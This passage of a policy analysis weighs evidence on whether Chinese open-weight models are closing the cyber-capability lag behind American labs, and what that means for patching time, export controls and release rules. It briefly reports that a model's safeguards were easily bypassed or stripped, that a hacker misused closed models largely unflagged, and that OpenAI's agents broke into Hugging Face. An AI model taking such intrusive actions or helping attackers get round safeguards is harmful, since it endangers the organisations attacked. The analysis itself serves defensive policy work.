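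The score gap, like the lag, is smallest just after a follower releases a new model. On 23 October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Google's new Gemini 4 Argon was 3 points behind the leaders on Epoch AI's general index, the closest Google had been since February. Seventeen days later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174, and the unchanged Gemini was then 8 points behind.

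GLM-5.3's position on Epoch AI's cyber index changed in the same way. It scored 160, 5 points below Mythos Preview. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had raised the top score to 171, so GLM-5.3 was 11 points behind. Mantell and Stewart caution that some of the scores are based on only a few tests.

A widely quoted estimate of the national gap has the same weakness. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a Bloomberg Intelligence finding that the gap had fallen from 15% earlier in the year to 9% in May, and to 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. The 3% figure came just after that launch and before Fable 5.2. But the May figure also came soon after a Chinese launch, DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, so timing may not explain the fall from 9% to 3%. The article doesn't name the tests used, and saturation could also have reduced the percentages.

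An analyst can limit the effect of timing by measuring the gap on the day of each follower's launch and comparing only those launch-day gaps with each other. Averaging the gap over every day of the year would also work.

### Cyber skill and general ability

If Chinese labs were catching up with American labs overall, the lag should shrink in other skills as well as in security. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 matched a model from February 2026 on cyber tasks but only one from December 2025 overall. This two-month difference fits the idea that cyber skill had moved ahead of general skill, but it is small, and matching a model to the nearest earlier release is imprecise.

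CAISI's results also show how much the size of the general gap depends on the test.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Best American model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS AIME 2025 (school competition mathematics) | 98.6% | 100% | 1.4 points |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 91.4% | 95.5% | 4.1 points |
| SWE-Bench Verified (public programming test) | 75.3% | 89.6% | 14.3 points |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (security puzzles) | 39.3% | 70.5% | 31.2 points |
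| ExploitBench (exploit development) | 21.4% | 57.2% | 35.8 points |
| PortBench (private programming test) | 41.7% | 80.1% | 38.4 points |

The mathematics test is saturated, so similar scores on it don't show that the two countries' models are equally capable. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 was as far behind as it was on exploit development. PortBench is private and tests a different kind of programming from SWE-Bench Verified, so we can't tell from the table which difference made the gap wider. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI measured it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

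In October 2025, Epoch AI found that open-weight models were on average three months, or about 7 points, behind the best models on its general index. In May 2026, it put the average since January at four months, or 8 points. The difference may be noise, but the two measurements don't show the general gap narrowing.

Over roughly the same period, AISI's estimate of the cyber lag fell from 6–10 months to 4–7 months. The two organisations use different methods, so their figures are only roughly comparable. If we take the figures at face value, open-weight models were much further behind in security than in general ability in 2025, and the two lags were similar by mid-2026. This would fit with developers neglecting security at first and then starting to work on it. If so, the cyber lag could stop shrinking once it reaches the general lag.

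Another check is to compare models on a skill that few developers train for. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which models reason about photos of furniture assembly. The best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open-weight models were about seven months behind, compared with four months on the general index. We would expect a larger gap on this test if followers concentrate on the skills that well-known benchmarks measure, but one unusual test of visual reasoning can't establish that they do.

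Computing power is relevant to whether the labs could stay close. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, and that new capacity is doubling every nine months. If both countries' totals grew at that rate, China would need nearly three doublings, or a little over two years, to reach the current American level.

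Chinese models are much less than two years behind, so computing power alone can't determine the lag. More efficient training, published research and distillation could help explain the difference. The ratio is also an imperfect measure of the computing power each lab can use. Companies spend much of theirs on serving customers, and a Chinese lab can rent chips abroad. Kratsios has accused Moonshot AI of using advanced Nvidia chips that are subject to US export controls.

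### The best case on each side

The best evidence that the gap is narrowing comes from several labs and several kinds of test. A Z.ai model came close to Mythos Preview at exploit development, and a Moonshot AI model matched Mythos 5 on AISI's network ranges. These tests were hard enough to separate weaker models, and outside testers confirmed the results. Both labs had been far behind two months earlier. AISI found a shorter cyber lag in 2026 than in 2025, and CAISI's estimate of China's overall lag fell from about eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April to about six for GLM-5.2 in June.

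American politicians have drawn a stronger conclusion. In a November report, the House Committee on Homeland Security and the House committee on China say that the assumption of a safe six-month lead "no longer holds" in areas such as cybersecurity. Their main example is Anthropic's finding that GLM-5.3 was comparable to Mythos Preview, which they note was five months old by then. A five-month lag is only one month shorter than the old assumption and still far from parity. The committees also argue that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, so they see the lead as shrinking but don't treat the labs as equals.

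Matches by several labs are also weaker evidence than they seem. If the labs all learned from the same American models, their successes are not independent. Having more followers also tends to bring the best of them closer to the leader. If each of four labs had an independent 20% chance of matching the leader in a given period, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. A country can therefore get closer to the frontier by adding competent labs, even if no individual lab is gaining on the leader.

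The strongest argument that the gap is not narrowing is that the Chinese models matched or approached American models that newer American models had already passed. GLM-5.3 approached Mythos Preview after Mythos 5 was out, and Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 after GPT-6 Astra had gone further. A constant lag would produce the same sequence. The general index shows no narrowing, and AISI judged in December that the cyber gap had broadly held since July. The drop in CAISI's estimate from eight months to six is open to doubt, because the April assessment covered abstract reasoning and the July report lists no test of it.

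Both cases can be partly right because they cover different periods and skills. The evidence suggests that Chinese labs' lag behind American ones in cyber skills really did shrink between 2025 and mid-2026, and has changed little since. There is much less evidence that Chinese labs have become closer to American ones in general.

The evidence is better for OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI was behind Anthropic at exploit development in the spring and ahead by September, so it was not trailing by a constant lag. In October, their best models were level on Epoch AI's cyber index and its general index. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 then scored 5 points higher than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the general index, so the two companies are better described as trading the lead than as converging.

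### What would count as strong evidence

A claim that one lab is closing in on another would be convincing if it met four conditions:

- **Several points in time.** The tester measures the lag at three or more dates with the same method, and at the same stage after each follower's launch. Two measurements can show a change but not whether it continues.
- **Unsaturated private tests.** The leading models still fail many of the tasks, and neither lab could have trained on them. The tester includes the leader's restricted models.
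- **More than one skill.** The lag shrinks in programming, science and long office tasks as well as in security, and preferably also in a skill that no developer advertises.
- **Results from before a skill was targeted.** The tester measures the follower before and after it begins special training, and compares any gain in that skill with gains in others.

AISI's cyber estimates come closest to meeting these conditions, but they cover only security and only two main periods. Testers could fill some of the gaps later by running GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 and Z.ai's next model on the same new set of private tasks, because anyone who has downloaded the older models' open weights can keep using them. Doing the same for Mythos Preview and its successors would require Anthropic to keep the old models available to testers with their filters off.

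## Work out what a shorter lag means for defenders and for policy

Whether or not the gap between labs is closing, a lag of a few months limits the time defenders have to repair their software, which AISI calls preparation time. This period starts when a closed model becomes available to defenders and ends when anyone can run an equally capable model without the same safeguards.

### How long users have to install fixes

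People who find a vulnerability commonly give the software's maker 90 days to repair it before they publish the details. Users then need time to install the fix. The time they have before attackers can run an open-weight model as good as the one that found the flaw is:

Time to install = lag − time to find the flaw − time to repair it

If a defender finds the flaw on the first day and the maker takes the full 90 days to fix it, AISI's lag of 4 to 7 months leaves users about one to four months to install the fix. The table gives these figures in days and includes two real pairs of models and two cases where the defender finds the flaw later.

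| Case | Lag | Flaw found | Repair takes | Left to install |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's shortest lag | 122 days | Day 0 | 90 days | 32 days |
| AISI's longest lag | 213 days | Day 0 | 90 days | 123 days |
| Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3 | 143 days | Day 0 | 90 days | 53 days |
| Mythos 5 to Kimi K3.1 Pro | 148 days | Day 0 | 90 days | 58 days |
| Shortest lag, later find | 122 days | Day 60 | 90 days | −28 days |
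| Shortest lag, later find, quick repair | 122 days | Day 60 | 30 days | 32 days |

The lags for the real pairs end on the day people could download the open model's weights. The matches are rough. GLM-5.3's match covers only exploit development, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's covers only AISI's network ranges. In the fifth row, attackers could run the open model four weeks before a fix existed.

When the lag shrinks, the time left to install fixes shrinks by a larger percentage, because repairs take as long as before. If the lag falls from seven months to four (43%), the time to install falls from 123 days to 32 (74%). Speeding up repairs by a month helps users as much as lengthening the lag by a month, and governments have more influence over repairs than over Chinese release dates.

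Repairs often take more than 90 days. By November, maintainers had fixed only about 12% of the reports Anthropic had sent them, though some reports were recent. The preparation time was also less useful to anyone outside the roughly fifty organisations that first had access to the model.

A published fix creates a risk because attackers can study it to learn what the flaw was. ExploitBench tests a similar situation by giving the model the fix. A model that couldn't have found the flaw itself may still be able to exploit it against people who haven't installed the fix. For those people, the lag in exploit development matters more than the lag in discovery.

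### Most attackers don't need the best model

Suppose breaking into a small company with outdated software takes a model that scores at least 40 on some test. The best closed model scores 80 and the best open-weight model scores 50. The open-weight model is far behind, but a criminal can already use it for the break-in. If a new closed model then scores 95, the gap grows, but what the criminal can do with the open-weight model doesn't change.

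*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a case that the security firm OALABS Research investigated. A lone hacker used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies in partly automated attacks. He was careless enough to edit his CV on the server he was attacking from, and the models supplied much of the skill he lacked. By June 2026, GLM-5.2 had got as far as Opus 4.5 on AISI's network ranges, and CAISI had placed its overall ability near that of GPT-5.2. So roughly six or seven months after those closed models came out, anyone could download a model that was about as capable. Uren thought that a smaller open-weight model, Qwen 3.6, would already have been enough for the attacks, but gave no test results for it.

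Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that no single task holds back most of the criminal economy. A model that criminals run privately could help them at every stage, from breaking in to spreading across a network. On this view, GLM-5.2 mattered more than Mythos despite ranking lower.

The best model still matters for well-defended targets. Kimi K3 completed no exploit against Chrome's engine in the government tests, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* takes this as a sign that open-weight models may be less of a threat than the alarm over them suggests. That is reasonable for attacks on browsers, but the hacker in Uren's case targeted exposed services, which are often much easier to attack. The best model also helps defenders, since it can find flaws that attackers' models would miss.

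There is little evidence of harm from the newest open-weight models. Blog Donweb's *GLM-5.3* reports that on 6 October the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to GLM-5.3. Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models. But the weights had been out for only 39 days, and a developer has no records of what a model does on an attacker's own machine. An attack could easily have gone unnoticed or unattributed for that long.

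Attackers have used other open tools. The House Committee on Homeland Security and the House committee on China cite public reports of breaches at several large South Korean banks in late September and early October. The attacker used a Chinese open-source tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. CAISI had just named GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks, so the attacker seems to have succeeded without using the best one available.

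### The dispute over open weights

A developer that releases a closed model too early can withdraw it or tighten its filters, but a developer that publishes weights can do neither. The House committees also say that removing the safeguards costs only "a few thousand dollars in compute". AISI therefore describes the risk of misuse as persistent and irreversible. This is a reason to demand more evidence of safety before releasing weights than before delaying their release, since a developer can end a delay.

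The value of waiting to publish a model depends on what other developers do. If a rival will publish an equally capable model in two months, a developer that never publishes its own keeps the capability from attackers for only two months.

Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic concluded that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increase the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors, though they added that the model could help defenders too. *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) places this warning in a wider dispute between two chief executives. Anthropic's Dario Amodei favours caution, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang wants the United States to develop more open models. Both have money at stake, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model.

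The article also quotes Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, who supports open models and has no product to sell. She says the clearest argument for them is that they prevent a mass concentration of power. AISI lists more practical benefits. An organisation can run an open-weight model without sending data to anyone, adapt it to a task and rely on it not to change or disappear. Some safety research also requires access to the weights.

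The best-known example of a defender benefiting is Hugging Face, the platform that OpenAI's agents broke into in July. According to Axios, the company said it had used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach involving OpenAI's models after guardrails stopped leading American models from helping. GLM-5.2 had refused none of ten exploit-development tasks in CAISI's safeguards test, and the same willingness that helped Hugging Face's investigators also makes the model useful to attackers.

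The incident shows that safeguards on closed models can hinder defenders, though one incident can't show whether defenders gain more than attackers overall. Uren's case shows that the safeguards don't stop every attacker. Across more than 1,000 of the hacker's sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Uren says this is because legitimate security work and criminal hacking look the same unless you know what the user intends. Trusted access programmes try to solve this by checking who the user is. They can help an organisation that has registered in advance, but not one that has no account and needs help during a breach.

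### Z.ai's two-week delay

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, it gave selected security partners access but held back the weights while it worked on safeguards. The weights appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August, according to *GLM-5.3*, an article on the German site KIberblick. Their licence was not the permissive MIT licence that Z.ai had used for GLM-5.2. The article gives a minimum size of 217 GB, far more than an ordinary laptop's memory, though an attacker could rent a larger machine.

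Z.ai presented the release as help for defenders, writing that an open world "must also have an open shield". It offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. It also acknowledged that it could not control how people used or changed the model once the weights were public.

KrASIA, an Asian business outlet, described the delay as time for extra security checks before a "trusted access" programme. It treated the launch mainly as a sign that Z.ai was closing the gap in a narrow set of skills but had not overtaken the American labs overall. Axios focused more on the speed of the release and wrote that Chinese labs were moving ahead while some American ones slowed down over security risks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasted Z.ai's temporary guardrails with the permanent registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require for their most capable cyber models. It said the launch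 had made both sides of the open-weights debate more credible.

The delay gave defenders two more weeks to prepare, but that was too short for most repairs. If a security partner used GLM-5.3 to find a flaw on 14 August, the software's maker still had 76 days of a 90-day disclosure period left when the weights came out. Waiting the full 90 days would have moved the release to 12 November. But Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November, so a longer delay by Z.ai alone would have kept a model this capable from attackers only until then.

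The work on safeguards seems to have achieved little. Fasano and colleagues found the safeguards easy to bypass a month later, and stronger ones would not have stopped people who removed them from their own copies of the model.

### Restricted release and trusted access

Anthropic argued that restricting Mythos Preview gave trusted defenders a head start. Supporters of restricted release argue that a shorter lag makes that head start more valuable, because the people who maintain critical software have only a few months to act. Opponents say the shorter lag makes restriction futile. Uren calls the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors an "unwinnable battle" and wants governments to concentrate on securing computer systems.

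The preparation-time formula helps show when each side is right. If repairs take 90 days, a seven-month lag leaves time to find flaws, repair them and install the fixes. If the lag is only three months, attackers get an equal model at about the time the first fixes appear. Restricting the model then helps patching much less, and most defenders have still gone without the better model.

Giving more defenders early access would answer part of the objection. President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), tells agencies to make it easier for operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to obtain security tools, including, where appropriate, the most capable models. The order also creates a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for vulnerabilities and the distribution of fixes. That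 could speed up repairs, which would help however long the lag is. But the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order relies on existing budgets and that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse.

### Export controls on American models

Ten days after the order, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. The department worried that users might get around the models' cyber safeguards. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). According to Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the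 U.S. AI Industry?*, the licence requirement was the first US export control on an AI model rather than on chips. The government had reversed the decision by the start of July.

Graylin and Rosenwasser oppose the controls but set out the case for them. A model like Mythos could give a hostile state or group real advantages against fragile financial systems and infrastructure if its safeguards failed. A supporter could add that when rivals are only months behind, a little access to the best model might let them catch up.

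Graylin and Rosenwasser draw the opposite conclusion from the narrow gap. Foreign customers who lose access to an American model can switch to a Chinese one that is nearly as good. On OpenRouter, which routes requests to many companies' models, Chinese open-weight models grew from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. That figure probably overstates their share of the whole market, since many customers buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Graylin and Rosenwasser also point out that up to 70% of technical staff at the leading American labs are foreign-born, so a ban on access by foreign nationals could keep many of a lab's own engineers from using its best models.

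The lag limits how long such a control can work. Even if the June controls had stayed in force, 145 days later foreign users could have downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is as good as Mythos 5 at attacking simulated networks. An attacker who could make do with a less capable model would have had a shorter wait.

Controls on American services also don't stop a Chinese company from publishing weights. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox*, even the Biden administration's January 2025 export rule, which covered some closed models' weights, exempted published weights. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only if they target the right chokepoints.

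Restricting publication inside the United States raises legal problems. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models. It is also unsettled whether model weights count as speech protected by the First Amendment. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommends building speech protections into any licensing system without waiting for an answer.

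### The voluntary testing framework

The June order also sets up a way for the government to examine models before release. The director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be at cyber tasks to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can then give the government up to 30 days of access to such a model before releasing it to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order bars using this provision to create a licensing requirement. An earlier draft had proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, according to The Next Web.

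A supporter can argue that a short lag makes early testing urgent, since an open-weight copy of any dangerous ability may be only months away. An opponent can use the same lag to show what testing costs. If reviews delayed each American release while Chinese developers kept to their schedule, they would use up the following shares of the American lead:

| Length of review | Share of a 4-month lead | Share of a 7-month lead |
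|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 25% | 14% |
| 90 days | 74% | 42% |

These are worst cases. If a developer runs a government review alongside its own safety tests, the release may not slip at all. Officials could also use the 30 days to search critical software for flaws. Defenders would then lose little preparation time, even if the developer lost some of its lead.

The Congressional Research Service also points out that major developers may decline to take part, the definition of a covered model may be too narrow, and 30 days may be too short to identify the risks. The most obvious gap is that a Chinese developer has little reason to hand its model to the US government before publishing the weights.

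The administration has not published the framework, so outsiders can't yet check how it works. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI…*, notes that they don't know which models it covers or whether it bars developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a ban could stop AISI from testing American models before release. The advocacy group Protect Democracy has sued for information about the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

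### Controls on chips

The United States also restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argues that well-designed controls delay China's ability to train and use frontier models and give the United States time to speed up its own deployment of AI (FDD, 2025). Supporters consider any delay worthwhile when the lead is only a few months.

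Opponents of export controls treat the narrow gap as proof that the controls failed. Graylin and Rosenwasser write that the gap shrank during three years of tightening restrictions, and suspect that the controls sped this up by forcing China to build a cheaper system of its own. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power, but argues that better algorithms and model designs increasingly make up for the shortfall. Just Security takes a middle position, that controls may gain time but can no longer determine who leads in AI.

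The size of the lag can't settle this argument. If Chinese labs are six months behind with the controls, they might have been two months behind without them, or they might still have been six. Analysts would need evidence of what the labs did when chips were scarce, such as whether they delayed training runs or turned away customers.

Chip controls also do little to limit the use of models that are already public. They may slow the training of the next Chinese model, but a criminal in another country can still rent a machine and run one that has already been released.

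### The House chairmen's proposals

On 20 November, the chairmen of the two House committees published 12 recommendations, which Smalley (2026) summarises in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. The chairmen want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They also propose an American open-weight initiative, systematic testing of Chinese models and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the AI components in a product. A bill that Congress was considering in September would also promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

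The chairmen worry that Chinese models are now good enough to spread widely. They compare the models to equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which American phone networks bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace such equipment. The chairmen add that a model is harder to trace than a radio on a tower, because companies can adapt it, rename it and build it into other products.

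A critic can argue that a ban would make companies give up models that are cheap and nearly as good as the best. How much the companies would lose depends on how good the American open-weight replacements are. By Raschka's figures for early December, a company that switched from Kimi K3.1 Pro to Amazon's Ergo would lose about 84 days of progress in general ability. A better American open-weight model would reduce that loss, which supports the chairmen's proposal to build one.

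The proposals mainly address the risks of depending on Chinese models, such as hidden behaviour and later price rises. They would do much less about attackers, who would ignore a rule for federal contractors.

### Slowing development

In a June essay, Amodei endorsed binding tests before release, with government power to block unsafe models. Graylin and Rosenwasser call this a reversal, because leading American labs had argued for years that they could not slow down while China raced ahead.

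Opponents of slowing down say a two-month pause would give up half of a four-month lead. Supporters can answer that a narrow gap makes a pause more useful if followers learn from the leader's models, because the followers would then slow down too. The effect on preparation time depends on whether followers do learn from those models. Suppose a leader planned to finish a model in January and a follower would publish an equal one in June.

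| | Leader's model | Open-weight match | Preparation time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | January | June | 5 months |
| Two-month pause, follower independent | March | June | 3 months |
| Two-month pause, follower relies on the leader | March | August | 5 months |

If the follower works independently, the pause takes away two of defenders' five months with the better model. If the follower depends on the leader's outputs, they keep all five and get two more months to strengthen their systems before either model exists. Evidence about distillation therefore matters more to this decision than another benchmark result.

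Graylin and Rosenwasser also doubt that China is trying to build the best model as fast as possible. After Washington allowed limited sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, Beijing discouraged Chinese labs from buying it, even though it was better than the Chinese chips available to them. Graylin and Rosenwasser see this as a sign that China puts other goals first. But China could also be accepting weaker chips now so that it can compete without American suppliers later.

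### International agreement

A narrow gap can make an agreement between the United States and China look more necessary. If Chinese developers publish models as capable as the ones American companies restrict, the United States alone can't keep those abilities from attackers. China will have the same problem once American companies release equally capable open-weight models. Opponents can reply that when two countries are close, either could take the lead by breaking the agreement for a few months, so they would need strict checks on each other's labs. A short breach would matter less if one country led by several years.

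China already reviews AI services before release. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that more than 700 models had completed the required filing by the end of 2025, and they conclude that such reviews can coexist with a fast-moving industry. But the reviews may not cover the risks that worry defenders. GLM-5.3's weak safeguards suggest that China either doesn't screen published weights for cyber misuse or doesn't do so strictly.

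Beijing might restrict such models for its own reasons. The House committees mention reports that it has considered limiting overseas access to its most advanced models. If it did, defenders would have more time to prepare, even without a treaty, until a developer in another country published an equally capable model.

### Capability thresholds and rankings

A rule can depend on what a model can do or on how it compares with other models. The June order uses a capability threshold to define a "covered frontier model". A rule that restricted only the best model, or that allowed a pause only while American labs were six months ahead, would depend on how models compare.

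The table applies two invented rules to the same models. The first restricts any model that scores above 50 on a test, and the second restricts only the best model.

| Month | Leader's score | Follower's score | Threshold rule restricts | Ranking rule restricts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 60 | 35 | Leader | Leader |
| September | 80 | 58 | Both | Leader |

By September, the follower is almost as capable as the model that both rules restricted in April, but the ranking rule doesn't restrict it because the leader has improved since then. If the danger comes from what an attacker can do with a model, the threshold rule is better. It also doesn't require officials to decide whether two models match.

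Thresholds need reliable measurements. If the threshold had been 5 out of 16 on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 would have been treated as harmless based on the Japanese AI Safety Institute's first score of 0.61, but restricted based on the corrected score of 8.34. Officials also have to update a threshold as defences improve, or it will eventually cover models that no longer pose much danger. The US government's tests are classified, so outsiders can't judge whether its threshold is set at the right level.

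Some people would allow the release of any open-weight model that adds little to what attackers can already download. This is also a ranking rule, and a series of small steps can defeat its purpose. If developers may publish models up to 5 points better than the best existing open-weight model, six successive releases can add 30 points without anyone breaking the rule.

Relative position is still the right measure for some decisions. A government has to compare its own labs with their rivals to know whether chip controls preserve a lead, or how much a pause would shrink it.

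### What to ask before acting on a parity claim

Officials need stronger evidence for actions that cost more. Suppose an action would prevent $100 million in losses if a parity claim is true and achieve nothing if it is false. If the action costs $10 million, it is worth taking when the claim has more than a 10% chance of being true, but if it costs $80 million, that chance must be more than 80%. Faster patching is useful even if the claim is false, so officials don't have to wait for proof before encouraging it. Withdrawing a model from all its users, as happened in June, requires much stronger evidence.

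Before acting, an official should ask for answers to these questions:

- At which skill do the models match, and is it the one that matters for this decision? A match on CyberGym says little about attacks on company networks.
- Which version of the leading model did the testers use, and has its developer released a better one since?
- How many attempts did each model make? Blog Donweb reports that GLM-5.3 built a working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts in Anthropic's test, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. If both models had 410 independent attempts, the 95% interval for Mythos Preview's lead runs from about −3 to +6 points, which establishes neither a lead nor a match to within 5 points.
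- When could people first download the weights, and what hardware do they need to run them?
- Which of the flaws that the restricted model found still have no fix, and how many operators of critical systems have installed the fixes that exist?
- Would the decision be different if the lag were two months, or eight? If not, the official can decide without settling the parity claim.
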